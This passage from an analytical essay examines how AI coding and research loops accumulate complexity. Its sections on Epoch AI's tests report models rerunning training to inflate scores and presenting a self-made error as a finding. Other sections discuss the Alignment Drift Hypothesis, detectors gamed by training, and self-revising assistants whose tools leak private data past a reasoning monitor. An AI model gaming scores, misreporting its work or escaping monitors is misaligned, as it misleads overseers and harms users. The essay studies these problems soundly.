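| Histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

Popularity doesn't explain the difference, since hobby projects with fewer than 100 stars had about the same erosion as established ones. The rates of increase are harder to compare. An agent's step is a set of new features, while a human project's step is the gap between two sampled commits, which could contain a lot of work or very little. The agents also started from nothing, while many of the human projects were already mature. A fairer test would have programmers work through the same checkpoints under the same conditions.

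Software engineers noticed this tendency long before language models wrote code. In the 1970s, Meir Lehman and Laszlo Belady studied successive releases of IBM's OS/360 operating system, and Lehman later formulated laws of software evolution. According to one law, a program in use has to keep changing or it becomes less and less satisfactory. According to another, a program's complexity increases as it changes unless people work to reduce it.

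Lehman's laws resemble McShea and Brandon's zero-force law, which also predicts an increase unless something opposes it. But Lehman was describing programs that people changed to meet new demands, and the complexity was a side effect, as in Stoltzfus's example of the cords behind the desk. Erosion rose in only 53% of the human projects in the table, perhaps because somebody tidied the others, which is compatible with the law's exception. Erosion measures where the complexity lies rather than how much there is, so this isn't a direct test.

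### Asking for cleaner code

The standard prompt gave the agents little reason to clean up their code. It told them to satisfy the specification and added, "That is all you need to do." Orlanski and colleagues therefore tried two other prompts with three OpenAI models. One listed wasteful habits to avoid, and the other required the agents to write a plan before any code.

Both prompts made the code cleaner. With the list of habits, GPT 5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21. The abstract reports an improvement in initial quality of up to a third, but the detailed results show reductions of up to 62.3% for erosion and 34.8% for verbosity. On average, the code still got worse by about 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint, but GPT 5.4's code improved from start to finish when it had the list.

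The benefit of a cleaner start can still last a long time. If one program begins 20 points cleaner than another and both decline by 1.3 points per checkpoint, the cleaner one takes about 15 checkpoints to fall to the other's starting level, and the longest problem in the benchmark has only eight. Over hundreds of rounds, however, the rate of decline matters more than the starting level, just as the two-rate model settles at the same level wherever it begins.

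GPT 5.5 wrote cleaner code with the list of habits, but the share of checkpoints it passed in full fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. The two prompts also raised the cost per checkpoint by an average of 12.1%. An operator who looked only at test results would have chosen the prompt that produced the messier code.

### When a score decides what survives

SlopCodeBench carries every version forward, however badly it performs. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) instead studies loops that use a score to choose which programs the model builds on. Its dataset, EvoTrace, contains 121 runs of 100 iterations each, across four search systems and five language models. The models wrote Python programs for mathematical problems, such as packing circles into a space, in 59 runs and C++ programs for competitive programming problems in the other 62.

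The best mathematical program at the end of a run was typically 1.33 times as long as the starting program and had 1.70 times as many numerical constants. The competitive programs, which were already long at the start, hardly changed in length. The requirements stayed fixed in both groups, so new features can't explain why the mathematical programs grew.

Most of the programs produced over the hundred iterations were dead ends. The final mathematical program was typically only six edits away from the starting program, and the final competitive one only four. Growth of 33% over six edits is about 5% per edit, which would be substantial if it continued, but the runs are too short to tell whether it would. Dependencies also had little time to form.

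About 30% of the lines that the models added were churn, meaning they were identical to lines the models had deleted earlier in the same lineage, typically five iterations before. At that rate, if each edit to a 100-line program deletes ten lines and adds ten, the model has written 200 lines after 20 edits, 60 of which it had deleted before, and the program still has 100 lines. Agents that only added code would have no deleted lines to bring back, so the 30% is a sign that these agents removed a lot. Some of the chains without selection similarly alternated between familiar programs.

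The count doesn't show why a line came back. The model may have restored a line that the program needed, or it may have been switching between two equally good versions. A common line such as "return best" could also match a deleted one by coincidence. The share of returning lines increased during 118 of the 121 runs, but some increase is likely even if the models edit the same way throughout, because the number of deleted lines keeps growing.

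Another test by Pelleriti and colleagues suggests that many late edits to the mathematical programs were unnecessary because the programs already had the structure they needed. They took programs from the middle of a run and adjusted only the numerical constants, using a standard optimization method with 24 trials per program. In 13 of 15 cases, the adjusted program did at least as well as the best one from the whole run.

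Some additions that created dependencies were useful from the start. Edits that brought in an external library had about 3.6 times the odds of raising the score. This suggests that the libraries were ordinary improvements, but a language model labelled the edits, and its labels for this type of edit agreed poorly with human readers' labels.

### Seventeen million lines of Lean

Both experiments use imperfect tests. A test for correctness can be close to perfect when the code is a mathematical proof written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs the distribution of primes. The proof, which Alpöge found with the company's AI, Claude, filled 175,187 files and 17,374,215 lines, according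 to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code.

The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its main mathematical library, certified the proof a day later. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four criteria: the statement of the hypothesis is correct, the code compiles, it proves that statement, and the proof is valid. None of these concerns length, so a version with ten million unnecessary lines would pass as easily as one without them.

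Every file in the map's import graph except the main one is used by at least one other file, so none is abandoned. Much of the code builds tools for the main argument. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the whole into 14 components. The hardest part uses several advanced areas of number theory to put an upper limit on certain sums over prime numbers. The proof then shows that a zero in the wrong place would break this limit.

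*刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports that a volunteer project called rh-trim found that the final argument made up only 6.6% of the proof. The rest built what the argument needed, including a lot of established mathematics that Lean's library lacked. The volunteers also tried to delete everything the final theorems didn't use, but this would have removed at most about 8% of the code, and they never got the reduced version to compile.

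A separate community effort got further. Dehaye (2026) reports in *News from the front lines of AI disruption* that by 26 November the effort had cut the proof by about a fifth, from 17.5 million lines to 13.7 million.

### How the short version was made

On 25 November, Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, released a far shorter proof, made with colleagues and Claude. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines of code, and a more readable edition has about 300,000. With comments and blank lines, the totals are 113,000 and 478,000. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the compact edition proves exactly the same five theorems as the original and passes all the checks.

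Sernau disclosed only part of the method. According to Jay, Sernau expanded the definitions into one long, flat proof, looked for simplifications, and then packed the result into definitions again. An editor who works on one file at a time normally can't see that two distant files repeat the same steps, because each file's details are hidden from the others. Expanding everything puts those steps side by side. Some parts needed completely new arguments, one of which removed the need for everything related to Vandiver's conjecture, another statement in number theory. Claude wrote all the code, while people provided direction and suggestions.

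Dropping unused tools can't account for most of the reduction. If the 6.6% refers to lines, the final argument alone took up more than 1.1 million lines in the original, about ten times the length of the entire compact edition. The rewrite must have shortened the argument as well as its supporting material.

The readable edition then replaced the long one in the community's shared repository. By the morning of 27 November, contributors had merged more than 2,000 further changes, yet the proof had grown slightly, from 477,927 lines to 480,238. The number of definitions and theorems that the result depends on had fallen by only 1.5%. Dehaye thinks the effort had become stuck and that only a much larger change could shorten the proof further. Two days is a short period, and some of the changes may not have been meant to shorten the proof. But the compact edition shows that the mathematics allowed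 a much shorter proof, which these edits did not reach.

A rewrite on this scale was safe because the theorem statements specify exactly what the proof must establish. Claude could discard almost any intermediate step, and the checker would reject the result if anything essential was missing. Most programs lack such a complete specification, so rewriting them is riskier.

### Whether this is constructive neutral evolution

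The long proof has some of the signs of CNE. Its parts depend on one another, little of it can be removed one piece at a time, and a much simpler design does the same job. Alpöge also wrote on X, "I bet most is unnecessary in the end" (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

However, CNE makes neutral additions to a simpler version that already works, and the long proof was the first working version in Lean. A more ordinary explanation for its length is that whoever finds a proof first usually takes whatever route gets there. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Terence Tao on the later stage when a result is "given its right proof rather than its first proof". Initially unneeded lemmas may still have become necessary within parts of the long version, but line counts don't show the order in which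 Claude wrote them.

SlopCodeBench also provides incomplete evidence for CNE. Most runs show one of the conditions, a bias towards concentrated and repetitive code. But the benchmark doesn't reject broken versions, so it lacks the purifying selection that would preserve dependencies. The share of programs that passed the core tests fell from 64.6% at the first checkpoint to 35.5% at the last.

Duplicated code grew by 96% over the runs and accounts for most of the rise in verbosity, but it rarely provides the kind of excess capacity that CNE needs. If one copy of a duplicated gene breaks, the other can still do its job. In a program, each caller normally uses one particular copy of a routine, so if an edit breaks that copy, an intact one elsewhere doesn't help. The copies can still diverge, as the zero-force law predicts.

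The growth in EvoTrace was modest and the lineages were short. In all three cases, the measurements cover the amount of code or its arrangement. To establish CNE, researchers would have to show that an old function came to depend on an addition it had once worked without.

### Deleting the same addition twice

Researchers could test this by deleting each addition from two versions of the program, the one that first included it and the final one. SlopCodeBench suits this experiment because its tests are grouped by checkpoint, so they can show whether a deletion breaks an old feature or a new one.

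Suppose that at the second checkpoint of the code-search problem, an agent adds a function that converts Windows line endings, although the code that reads files already does this. Deleting the function then would break nothing. At the fourth checkpoint, the agent rewrites the file reader and leaves out the conversion. All the tests still pass because the extra function converts the line endings. If the researchers delete it at the end, a test from the first checkpoint fails, even though the program once passed that test without the function.

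The two deletions can have several combinations of results:

| Deleted on arrival | Deleted at the end | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No test fails | No test fails | The code is surplus, has a backup, or does something the tests don't cover |
| A test for the new feature fails | The same test fails | The feature needed the code from the start |
| No test fails | Only tests for later features fail | Later features reuse the code |
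| No test fails | A test that predates the addition fails | The dependency may be a case of CNE |

Only the last row points to CNE, and it needs two further checks. First, the researchers would restore the older file reader's conversion and delete the extra function, to confirm that the simpler design still works with all the newer features. Second, they would check that neither the addition nor the later rewrite improved anything, including speed. If the rewrite made the program faster, the dependency would be a side effect of a real improvement.

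The experiment would need little compute for agent research. Ordinary programs usually give the same output every time, so evaluation noise is much less of a problem than in tests of the agents themselves. Testing 100 additions at each of eight checkpoints would take at most 800 runs of the test suite. To find the edit that made an addition necessary, researchers could run a binary search over the saved versions. With 64 versions, this takes about six tests if the dependency lasts once it has formed.

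Two additions can also back each other up, so deleting either one alone does no harm. Sixty additions that seem harmless on their own form 1,770 pairs. Instead of testing each pair, researchers could delete a random half of the 60 at a time. Each deletion has about a one-in-four chance of removing both members of a given pair, so after 16 random deletions, there is about a 99% chance that both have been removed together at least once. When a deletion breaks the program, restoring some of the missing parts would narrow down the cause. Pelleriti and colleagues' software for replaying runs can already remove parts of a program and retest it, so it could serve as a starting point.

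Comparing several kinds of run would help separate the causes. One group of agents would add new features at each checkpoint, while another would do only maintenance, such as adapting the program to a new version of a library. If dependencies in the last row formed just as often in the second group, new requirements could not be their main cause. In half of each group's runs, the loop would also reject any version that failed an earlier test. Under CNE, dependencies should last longer in those runs.

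## Whether undirected complexity threatens human value

A code base full of functions nobody needs may waste nothing but disk space. People value useful results, and they value being able to check and correct the systems that produce them. An argument that undirected complexity threatens either of these needs several steps:

1. An AI loop keeps changes that its tests cannot tell from no change at all.
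2. Those changes add more than they remove.
3. Later changes come to rely on the additions, so the loop can no longer drop them.
4. The loop's measures of worth do not track what people value.
5. Effort and structure therefore accumulate that people neither want nor can easily inspect.

The evidence for the biological part of this argument is uneven. Small tests let useless and mildly harmful edits through. Agents' code often grows, though many chains without selection settled into familiar forms. None of the experiments described so far shows an old function coming to depend on an addition it once worked without.

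How well the loop's measures match human value matters more than any of this. If a loop measured exactly what people value, including how easily they can read the result, it would reject clutter as soon as the clutter began to hurt them. A loop with a poor measure can waste much effort by selecting for the wrong thing, even without any neutral change.

Computing costs are one reason to doubt that waste could pile up, since every useless line in an agent's prompt adds to the cost of each run. But cost removes waste only if the loop takes it into account and can measure the difference, so it limits large, obvious waste much better than small additions that tests miss. A 50-token leftover in a 5,000-token prompt adds 1% to the cost of reading the prompt, which is probably less than the variation between two runs of the same task. A function that never runs adds almost nothing. In Sharma's simulation,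 the agents' networks grew ninefold even though larger genomes used more energy.

### Novelty, interestingness and learnability

An open-ended loop needs a way to judge its outputs without a fixed task's score. One option is novelty search, developed by Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, which selects the outputs whose behaviour differs most from earlier results, usually measured as the average distance to the nearest neighbours in an archive. This can solve problems that a direct search cannot. In a maze where the path towards the exit ends at a wall, a robot that keeps trying to get closer to the exit stays stuck, while one that keeps trying to end up somewhere new eventually gets out.

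The maze helps because its walls limit the number of ways to be different. Most problems have no such limit. Suppose a loop writes programs that forecast the temperature for 100 days, and the sensible programs differ from their neighbours by about one degree. If the real temperatures are around 10 °C, a program that forecasts 60 °C every day is about 50 degrees from all of them, so it is 50 times as novel. After that program joins the archive, one that forecasts −40 °C is novel too. There are far more wrong forecasts than right ones, so a search for novelty alone would spend nearly all its time on wrong ones. Group-Evolving Agents avoids this by multiplying novelty by performance, which gives a useless agent a score of zero.

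Defenders of undirected change can answer that useless variety may lead to later discoveries. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent had two ancestors that scored lower than their parents, so a loop that kept only improvements would have discarded part of its lineage. This is a good reason to keep an archive of varied designs, but a much weaker reason to keep useless parts inside a working program, because nothing depends on an archived design and people can ignore it until they want it.

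Another approach is to learn what people find interesting. OMNI, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2023, gives a language model the tasks an agent can already do and uses it to judge which new tasks would be interesting. It combines this judgement with a measure of whether the agent is making progress on a task. This is meant to avoid endless trivial variations, such as moving the same block to slightly different places.

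However, the language model rates a description of the output, and a worthless output can sound interesting. For example, a training method might include a "sleep phase" in which a network replays and reorganizes its memories. The idea sounds interesting, and the agent could get steadily better at implementing it. If the trained network performs just as well without the sleep phase, the output meets both criteria but is worth nothing to anyone who wants a better network.

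Language models are also imperfect judges of what experts want. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated AI-generated ideas derived from their own papers, and automated evaluators agreed only weakly with them. A small model trained on the scientists' ratings did up to 27% better than the leading models and came close to the consistency of human peer reviewers, so training can reduce the disagreement. But the scientists preferred ideas that resembled their own, and a model trained on their ratings would learn that preference along with their expertise.

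The most precise criterion comes from a 2024 definition by Edward Hughes and colleagues, which Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) adopt in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*. A system is open-ended if an observer finds its outputs both novel and learnable. Let *L*(*s*, *t*) be the observer's expected error in predicting the output of round *t* after seeing every output up to round *s*. The outputs are novel if, for every *s* < *t*, there is a later round *u* with

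*L*(*s*, *u*) > *L*(*s*, *t*)

An observer who stops watching will thus always meet some later output that is harder to predict. The outputs are learnable if, for every *s* < *t* < *u*,

*L*(*t*, *u*) < *L*(*s*, *u*)

so that watching for longer always helps. Random noise on a television is unpredictable, but it fails this second condition because watching more of it doesn't help anyone predict the rest.

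Pure drift satisfies both conditions. Suppose a program publishes one number per round, and each number is the last one plus or minus 1, with equal probability. The best prediction is the last number the observer saw, and the expected squared error is the number of rounds since then:

*L*(*s*, *t*) = *t* − *s*

An observer who stops watching the program at round 10 has an expected squared error of 10 when predicting round 20 and 100 when predicting round 110. The outputs are novel because this error grows for later rounds. They are also learnable, because an observer who watches until round 100 has an expected squared error of only 10 for round 110. The program can run forever and meet the definition in every round, even though nobody has any use for its numbers.

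The observer can rule out this example by measuring error differently, for instance by counting only predictions about things they care about. But then only the choice of error measure represents human value, and the definition doesn't help with that choice. Who the observer is also matters, because people may find a million-line history impossible to follow even if another AI system can learn from it.

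Sheth and colleagues argue that novelty makes open-ended systems hard to keep safe, since people can't assess in advance the risks of outputs they can't predict. The drifting number is a counterexample to the general claim, because people can know it will be harmless without being able to predict its value far ahead. The argument does hold for their own example, a system that produces scientific discoveries, because its possible outputs include harmful ones, such as a recipe for a dangerous virus.

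They also propose an "impossible triangle" of speed, novelty and safety, in which a system can have any two but not all three. They reason that work that is both safe and novel must go slowly enough for people to check it. This limit depends on how fast people can evaluate results, so better checking would relax it.

### What agents present as findings

Research is a good place to look for outputs that score well but are worth little, because a finding's value is harder to test than a program's. The research group Epoch AI gave models 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a technique for improving a trained language model, then compared their results with a recent paper the models hadn't seen. As Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, the best attempt, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the paper's gains after an adjustment for slower training. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved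 none. Both write-ups described the models' new mechanisms in detail, though these did little, and barely acknowledged the existing methods behind them.

That is similar to the imaginary sleep phase. A mechanism that does little is also the sort of part a loop might carry forward, and a confident write-up gives the next agent a reason to keep it.

Errors can enter the record in the same way. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs it was evaluating could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A later agent that accepted this finding might try to fix a weakness the models don't have.

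Epoch AI repeated its tests with newer models in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models met the standard the group sets for its employees. On research tasks, they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work. This preference for their own output is the most worrying for a loop in which one model both proposes and judges edits. An unbiased judge comparing a useless edit with the old version would keep the edit half the time. If the judge's preference for its own work raises that to 60%, the loop is selecting for useless edits.

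The preprint server arXiv also reported a surge of papers with little substance in October 2026. People can write such papers too, with or without AI, so the surge is weak evidence of what loops produce when left alone.

Two AI-written papers show how useless material can build up during revision. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central question of an unpublished paper and had that paper's authors grade the result. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each question. They handled the engineering well, but the graders rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

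The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers many times. When a reviewer criticized the study's design, they usually narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of changing the design. In its final review of its own paper, one agent criticized "a 40-line hedged block that argues with hypothetical reviewers". The agent added every caveat for a reason, so this isn't neutral change, but the paper got harder to read without getting closer to an answer. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so the budget put little pressure on them to cut anything.

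Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Other work better shows what agents can do when the measure is good. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents develop training methods to reduce ten known faults in language models, such as deception, and scored the methods on public benchmarks. The best methods also worked on larger models and on a benchmark the agents hadn't used. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. People had already built a reasonable test of something they value, and selecting methods on that test produced something they wanted.

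### AI reviewers of AI papers

Most research questions have no public benchmark, so many research loops use AI reviewers. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) summarizes the results of the largest trial so far, in which 35 human laboratories operated 936 agents over twelve weeks in 2026. The agents wrote 936 studies, reviewed one another's work and founded a journal. The journal's 1,408 reviews cost $52.65 in total, less than four cents each.

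Reviewers that read only the text found the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts. However, they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because those versions acknowledged the limitation. If the journal had rejected every paper that drew the objection, it would have accepted five faulty papers and six corrected ones. The share of faulty papers would barely have fallen, from 50% of submissions to 45% of publications.

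Running the code worked much better. An editor turned 276 of the reviewers' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the papers' data. The results overturned a paper's main conclusion for 77 of the 156 major criticisms and 24 of the 120 minor ones. In another case, an agent read the code of three submissions and found within 15 minutes that all three did something different from what the papers claimed. One of the three replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

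Even when careful checks of this kind show that a result is correct, they don't show whether anybody needs it. In continual learning, which studies how a model can learn new things without forgetting old ones, only 20% of the agents' 125 studies introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem, compared with 90% of 166 human papers. The comparison favors the humans because conferences had already selected their papers, while the agents' studies were unfiltered. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) describes the agents' research as rigorous but still in need of human guidance.

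Chains of citations among the agents' papers in the trial were no longer than chance would predict, which counts against runaway accumulation. If agents rarely build on one another's findings, useless findings still accumulate and are a nuisance, but people can discard them because few later results depend on them.

Other evidence on AI reviewers is mixed. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) presents an automated reviewer whose judgements agree fairly well with average expert opinion. The comparison isn't exact, because the human and automated figures come from different conferences. Agreement on ordinary papers also doesn't show how well a reviewer would judge papers that an agent has repeatedly revised to satisfy it.

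*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) warns against relying on the Stanford Agentic Reviewer alone. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, it was the most lenient reviewer available to the agents, and both agents gave too much weight to its favourable verdicts. The agents' other reviewers flagged many of the problems that the human experts later raised, but listed them among minor complaints. Since both papers were bad, the study can't show whether those reviewers can tell good papers from bad ones or simply reject everything.

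This makes some reports of success hard to interpret. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, ran an agent that chose its own questions and completed five studies on a laptop without human input on the research. AI reviewers that read only the papers placed all five at or near the level of a conference workshop. Those ratings may be right, but in the larger trial the same kind of reviewer could barely tell faulty drafts from corrected ones.

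### Whether people can still inspect the work

People could do the judging themselves, but they are slower than the agents. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes groups of agents that needed only a few weeks to produce notes, drafts, proofs and code that would take their operators months to review. It also cites a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and United Kingdom, in which 46% of those who save time by using AI spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. If agents produce work every week that takes eight weeks to review, a reviewer working continuously from the start will be 70 weeks behind after ten weeks.

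People and AI systems can simplify software by rewriting it, as they did with the long Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. This is a serious objection to the idea that accumulated complexity is permanent. But few programs have a specification as exact as a theorem statement. If the only specification is a set of tests, a rewrite that simplifies the code can also drop anything the tests miss, including features that people rely on.

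AI systems can also simplify code without a complete rewrite, and they can explain old code to people who don't have time to read it. Both abilities reduce the harm from clutter, but they don't correct a bad measure of worth. An agent that tidies a paper to please a lenient reviewer leaves its empty result unchanged. An explanation also helps only if it is right, and the write-ups in Epoch AI's test were misleading about what their methods did.

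The argument is strongest for research whose value nobody can test quickly, and weakest for mathematics and for programs with a precise specification. For research in between, its strength depends largely on whether anybody asks agents to simplify their work and checks what they removed.

### Structure, aims and gamed scores

People sometimes call any unwanted change in an AI system "drift", but three different processes can cause such a change. A system's structure can change, as when an agent gains useless functions. Its aims can change, so that it pursues something its developers didn't intend, possibly with no extra code. Or the system can exploit a flaw in its score on purpose.

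In Epoch AI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 exploited random variation in their scores. When they stopped making progress, they reran almost identical training runs and kept the best results. If a score varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs is on average 1.5 points above the true value. The transcripts show that both models recognized that the reruns would inflate their scores, which distinguishes this case from a loop accidentally accepting a useless change because of a lucky result. Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Owen and Bye leave open how much of this was cheating and how much was confusion. The agents studied by Kirgis and colleagues showed no significant behaviour of this kind and tended to abandon their more marketable claims.

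Each of the three processes takes a different experiment to detect. Scoring a method on a fresh run removes the advantage gained by selecting lucky results, but it leaves useless functions in place. Deleting functions can show that some are unnecessary, but it reveals little about aims. To detect a change in aims, researchers have to test the old and new versions in situations where the intended aim and some other aim call for different actions.

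### The Alignment Drift Hypothesis

An AI system is aligned if it pursues the aims its developers intended. In 2025, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal examined the hypothesis that an aligned system will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if developers keep selecting versions that appear aligned on fixed, unreliable tests.

The argument starts from the idea that alignment is a very specific state, like heat concentrated in a warm pot in a cold room. Random motion spreads the heat through the room because there are many more ways for it to be spread out than to stay in the pot. Similarly, if an AI system's weights or memory change at random, most changes should lead away from alignment.

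Developers can counter this by testing the system and correcting what they find, but any fixed test becomes less effective over time. Agents whose misalignment the test detects are corrected and may drift again later, while those whose misalignment it misses stay as they are. Undetectable misalignment therefore becomes more common. Clymer and colleagues compare this to training a language model against a fixed reward model, where too much training teaches the language model to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

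They then raise the best objection to their own argument. A system that is misaligned but passes every test is also in a very specific state, so it isn't obvious why random change should lead there. The argument works only if random change is more likely to lead to hidden misalignment than to alignment. They suggest that it is, because many more goals are compatible with hidden misalignment than with alignment. As far as they know, nobody has tested this.

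The asymmetry has the same form as Stoltzfus's systemic bias and the same weakness when applied to language models, which return to a few familiar forms instead of sampling the possible states evenly. Clymer and colleagues report a similar pattern in models' aims. Most examples of misalignment they have seen resemble characters from the training data or behaviour that training rewarded, not goals a model arrived at by chance. They also point to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose written reasoning is mostly benign even though its developers didn't train it to be harmless or honest.

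They built two toy models to find out how quickly drift might occur. One simulates 10,000 agents that differ in how likely they are to drift and how easily developers can detect it. Drift turned out to be slow, because agents that drift quickly get caught and removed early. A simple case shows why. Suppose an agent's chance of drifting in each round is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If it has stayed aligned for *n* rounds, its chance of drifting in the next one is

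1 / (*n* + 2)

which is one in 12 after ten rounds and one in 102 after 100. Selection for apparent alignment thus also favours agents that rarely drift. The result depends on such agents being available. If every agent had at least a 5% chance of drifting per round, the rate could never fall below 5%. In the simulation, too, misalignment built up faster when fewer of the starting agents had a low chance of drifting.

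The other toy model deals with gradual training. A detector reads the system's own internals, so training can change the detector's readings as well as the system. The readings are noisy and have a maximum of 1. If a fully aligned system's readings are centred on 1 with 10% noise, about half are capped at 1, and the average is 0.96. If training makes the detector exaggerate alignment by 0.2, the average rises to almost 1. Training therefore rewards exaggeration even when the system is fully aligned. Alignment can then fall to 0.8 before the average reading returns to its original 0.96.

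This resembles CNE, since the exaggeration hides later damage. But training favours the exaggeration from the start, so it isn't neutral when it appears. Clymer and colleagues also found that alignment in the model no longer falls to zero if distorting the detector makes the system slightly worse at its work. Whether this is true of real detectors would have to be tested.

The researchers ran a small experiment that gave real models dilemmas between obeying the law and preserving themselves. The results were inconclusive. Llama 70B showed little drift. In GPT-4o-mini, misalignment rose with further training and then fell, which the hypothesis doesn't predict. The researchers conclude that the hypothesis is probably false for current language-model agents and will probably turn out to be wrong or harmless, though it might describe more capable systems better.

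Sheth and colleagues make the weaker claim that a test of a system's alignment goes out of date if the system's goals can change as it runs. This is easier to accept because it requires only that some of the changes might be bad, not that most are.

### Safety failures in self-evolving assistants

SEABench tests whether agents become less safe as they revise their own harnesses. Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) built a personal assistant with access to a fictional user's emails, calendar, finances and health records. The agent can revise its rules, memory or tools during a series of ordinary tasks. The researchers then freeze it and give it new tasks that it could complete safely. They give the same tasks to an otherwise identical agent that never revised itself.

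The revised agents completed more of the new tasks (47.2% compared with 35.7%), but they failed on safety in 316 of 720 tests, while the unrevised agents never did. This difference is much larger than it would be in ordinary use, because the program had searched for tasks on which the revised agent failed and the unrevised one stayed safe. Across all the candidate tasks from the search, which give a fairer comparison, the revised agents failed in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the unrevised agents in 833 (24%). Even this gap may be too large, since the search was looking for failures, but it is good evidence that revision can make an agent less safe without any attacker.

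The failures came from changes that had been useful. One agent wrote a tool that removed private details only if the caller asked, when it should have left them out by default. Others took a shortcut from one task, such as combining information from different parts of the user's life, and made it a rule for all future tasks. The agents received feedback on whether they had completed a task but not on whether they had done so safely. This supports the earlier argument's step about measures that don't track human value, but not its steps about neutral change, because feedback on real tasks prompted the revisions.

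Das and colleagues call the result "endogenous misalignment", meaning misalignment that arises from the agent's own updates. The agent's aims need not change, although the name suggests they do. A badly designed tool can leak a medical record while the agent using it still intends only to book an appointment. The experiment compares whole agents, so it can't show which revision caused a failure. Researchers would need to compare two agents that differ in one rule or tool, as in the test of the bracket-repair function. The experiment is also weaker because one of the three models tested, Kimi K2.5, served as the judge.

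Where an agent stored its revisions affected both how often it failed and how easily people could notice the failures. Agents that revised their tools failed in 56% of the selected tests, compared with 39% for rules and 37% for memory. The researchers built a monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning and tested it on Kimi K2.5. The monitor caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the failures from rules or memory but only 55% of those from tools. When the fault lies inside a tool, the agent's reasoning can look harmless, so somebody has to read the code or check what the tool returns.

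## What pressure toward human value would have to do

Selection can push a loop to keep what already works, to avoid complexity that brings no benefit, and to produce what people value. A good software team does all three at once, so the pressures are easy to confuse, but each needs its own test.

Suppose a company has an agent maintain a program that ranks job applicants by how many words their cover letters share with the advertisement. The tests check that last year's applicants still come out in the same order, and a rule favours shorter code. After 200 rounds, the agent has deleted every unused function, halved the program's length and never failed a test. The program still rewards people for copying the advertisement. Nothing in the loop measures whether the top applicants turn out to be good at the job, so further rounds won't make the program better at identifying good applicants.

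Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, write the goal of a self-revising agent as a formula that keeps these pressures apart:

maximize the average of *R*, subject to average *C* ≤ *B* and *G* = 1

*R* is 1 if a verifier outside the loop accepts the agent's work on a task and 0 otherwise. *C* is the number of tokens (word fragments) the agent uses on a task, and *B* is the token budget. *G* is 1 if the changed code runs and the agent does no worse than the original on a separate set of tasks. The condition on *G* protects what already works, and the budget limits complexity that uses tokens. Human value enters only through *R*, which is an input to the formula.

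Even simple checks help to protect what works. When ELITE's developers removed its checks, it ended up worse than its initial agent. The checks also have to keep covering old tasks as the agent gains new abilities. *EvoHarnessBench* (2026) adds tools, skills and helper agents to a harness in stages, and reports that the growing harness can itself cause forgetting.

### Making size cost something

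Agents asked for clean code started with tidier code, but it still declined, so pressure against complexity has to act on what the loop keeps. The mildest form of this pressure is a preference for the smaller of two programs with equal scores. *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming* (2018) reviews a proof for an algorithm that mutates a single program on a test problem with *n* variables. If the program's size starts below 19*n*, it almost certainly stays below 20*n* for a time that grows exponentially with *n*. *Bounding Bloat in Genetic Programming* finds only moderate growth without this preference on two simple problems, but still recommends some control for anyone who wants a small solution.

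The preference applies only when scores are equal. Two equally good agents tie on a 60-task test about 7% of the time, so the preference would rarely make a difference in a noisy loop.

Parsimony pressure charges for size directly. A program of size ℓ and fitness *f* gets an adjusted fitness of *f* − *c*ℓ, where *c* is the price of one unit of size. If *c* is too low, programs keep growing, and if it is too high, the winners are tiny programs that solve nothing. Poli and McPhee used the size equation to find the value that stops growth. The expected change in mean size is proportional to the covariance between size and fitness, which becomes

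Cov(ℓ, *f* − *c*ℓ) = Cov(ℓ, *f*) − *c* × Var(ℓ)

where Var(ℓ) is the variance of program size. This is zero when

*c* = Cov(ℓ, *f*) / Var(ℓ)

That is the slope of the straight line that best predicts fitness from size, so the correction removes whatever advantage larger programs have on average.

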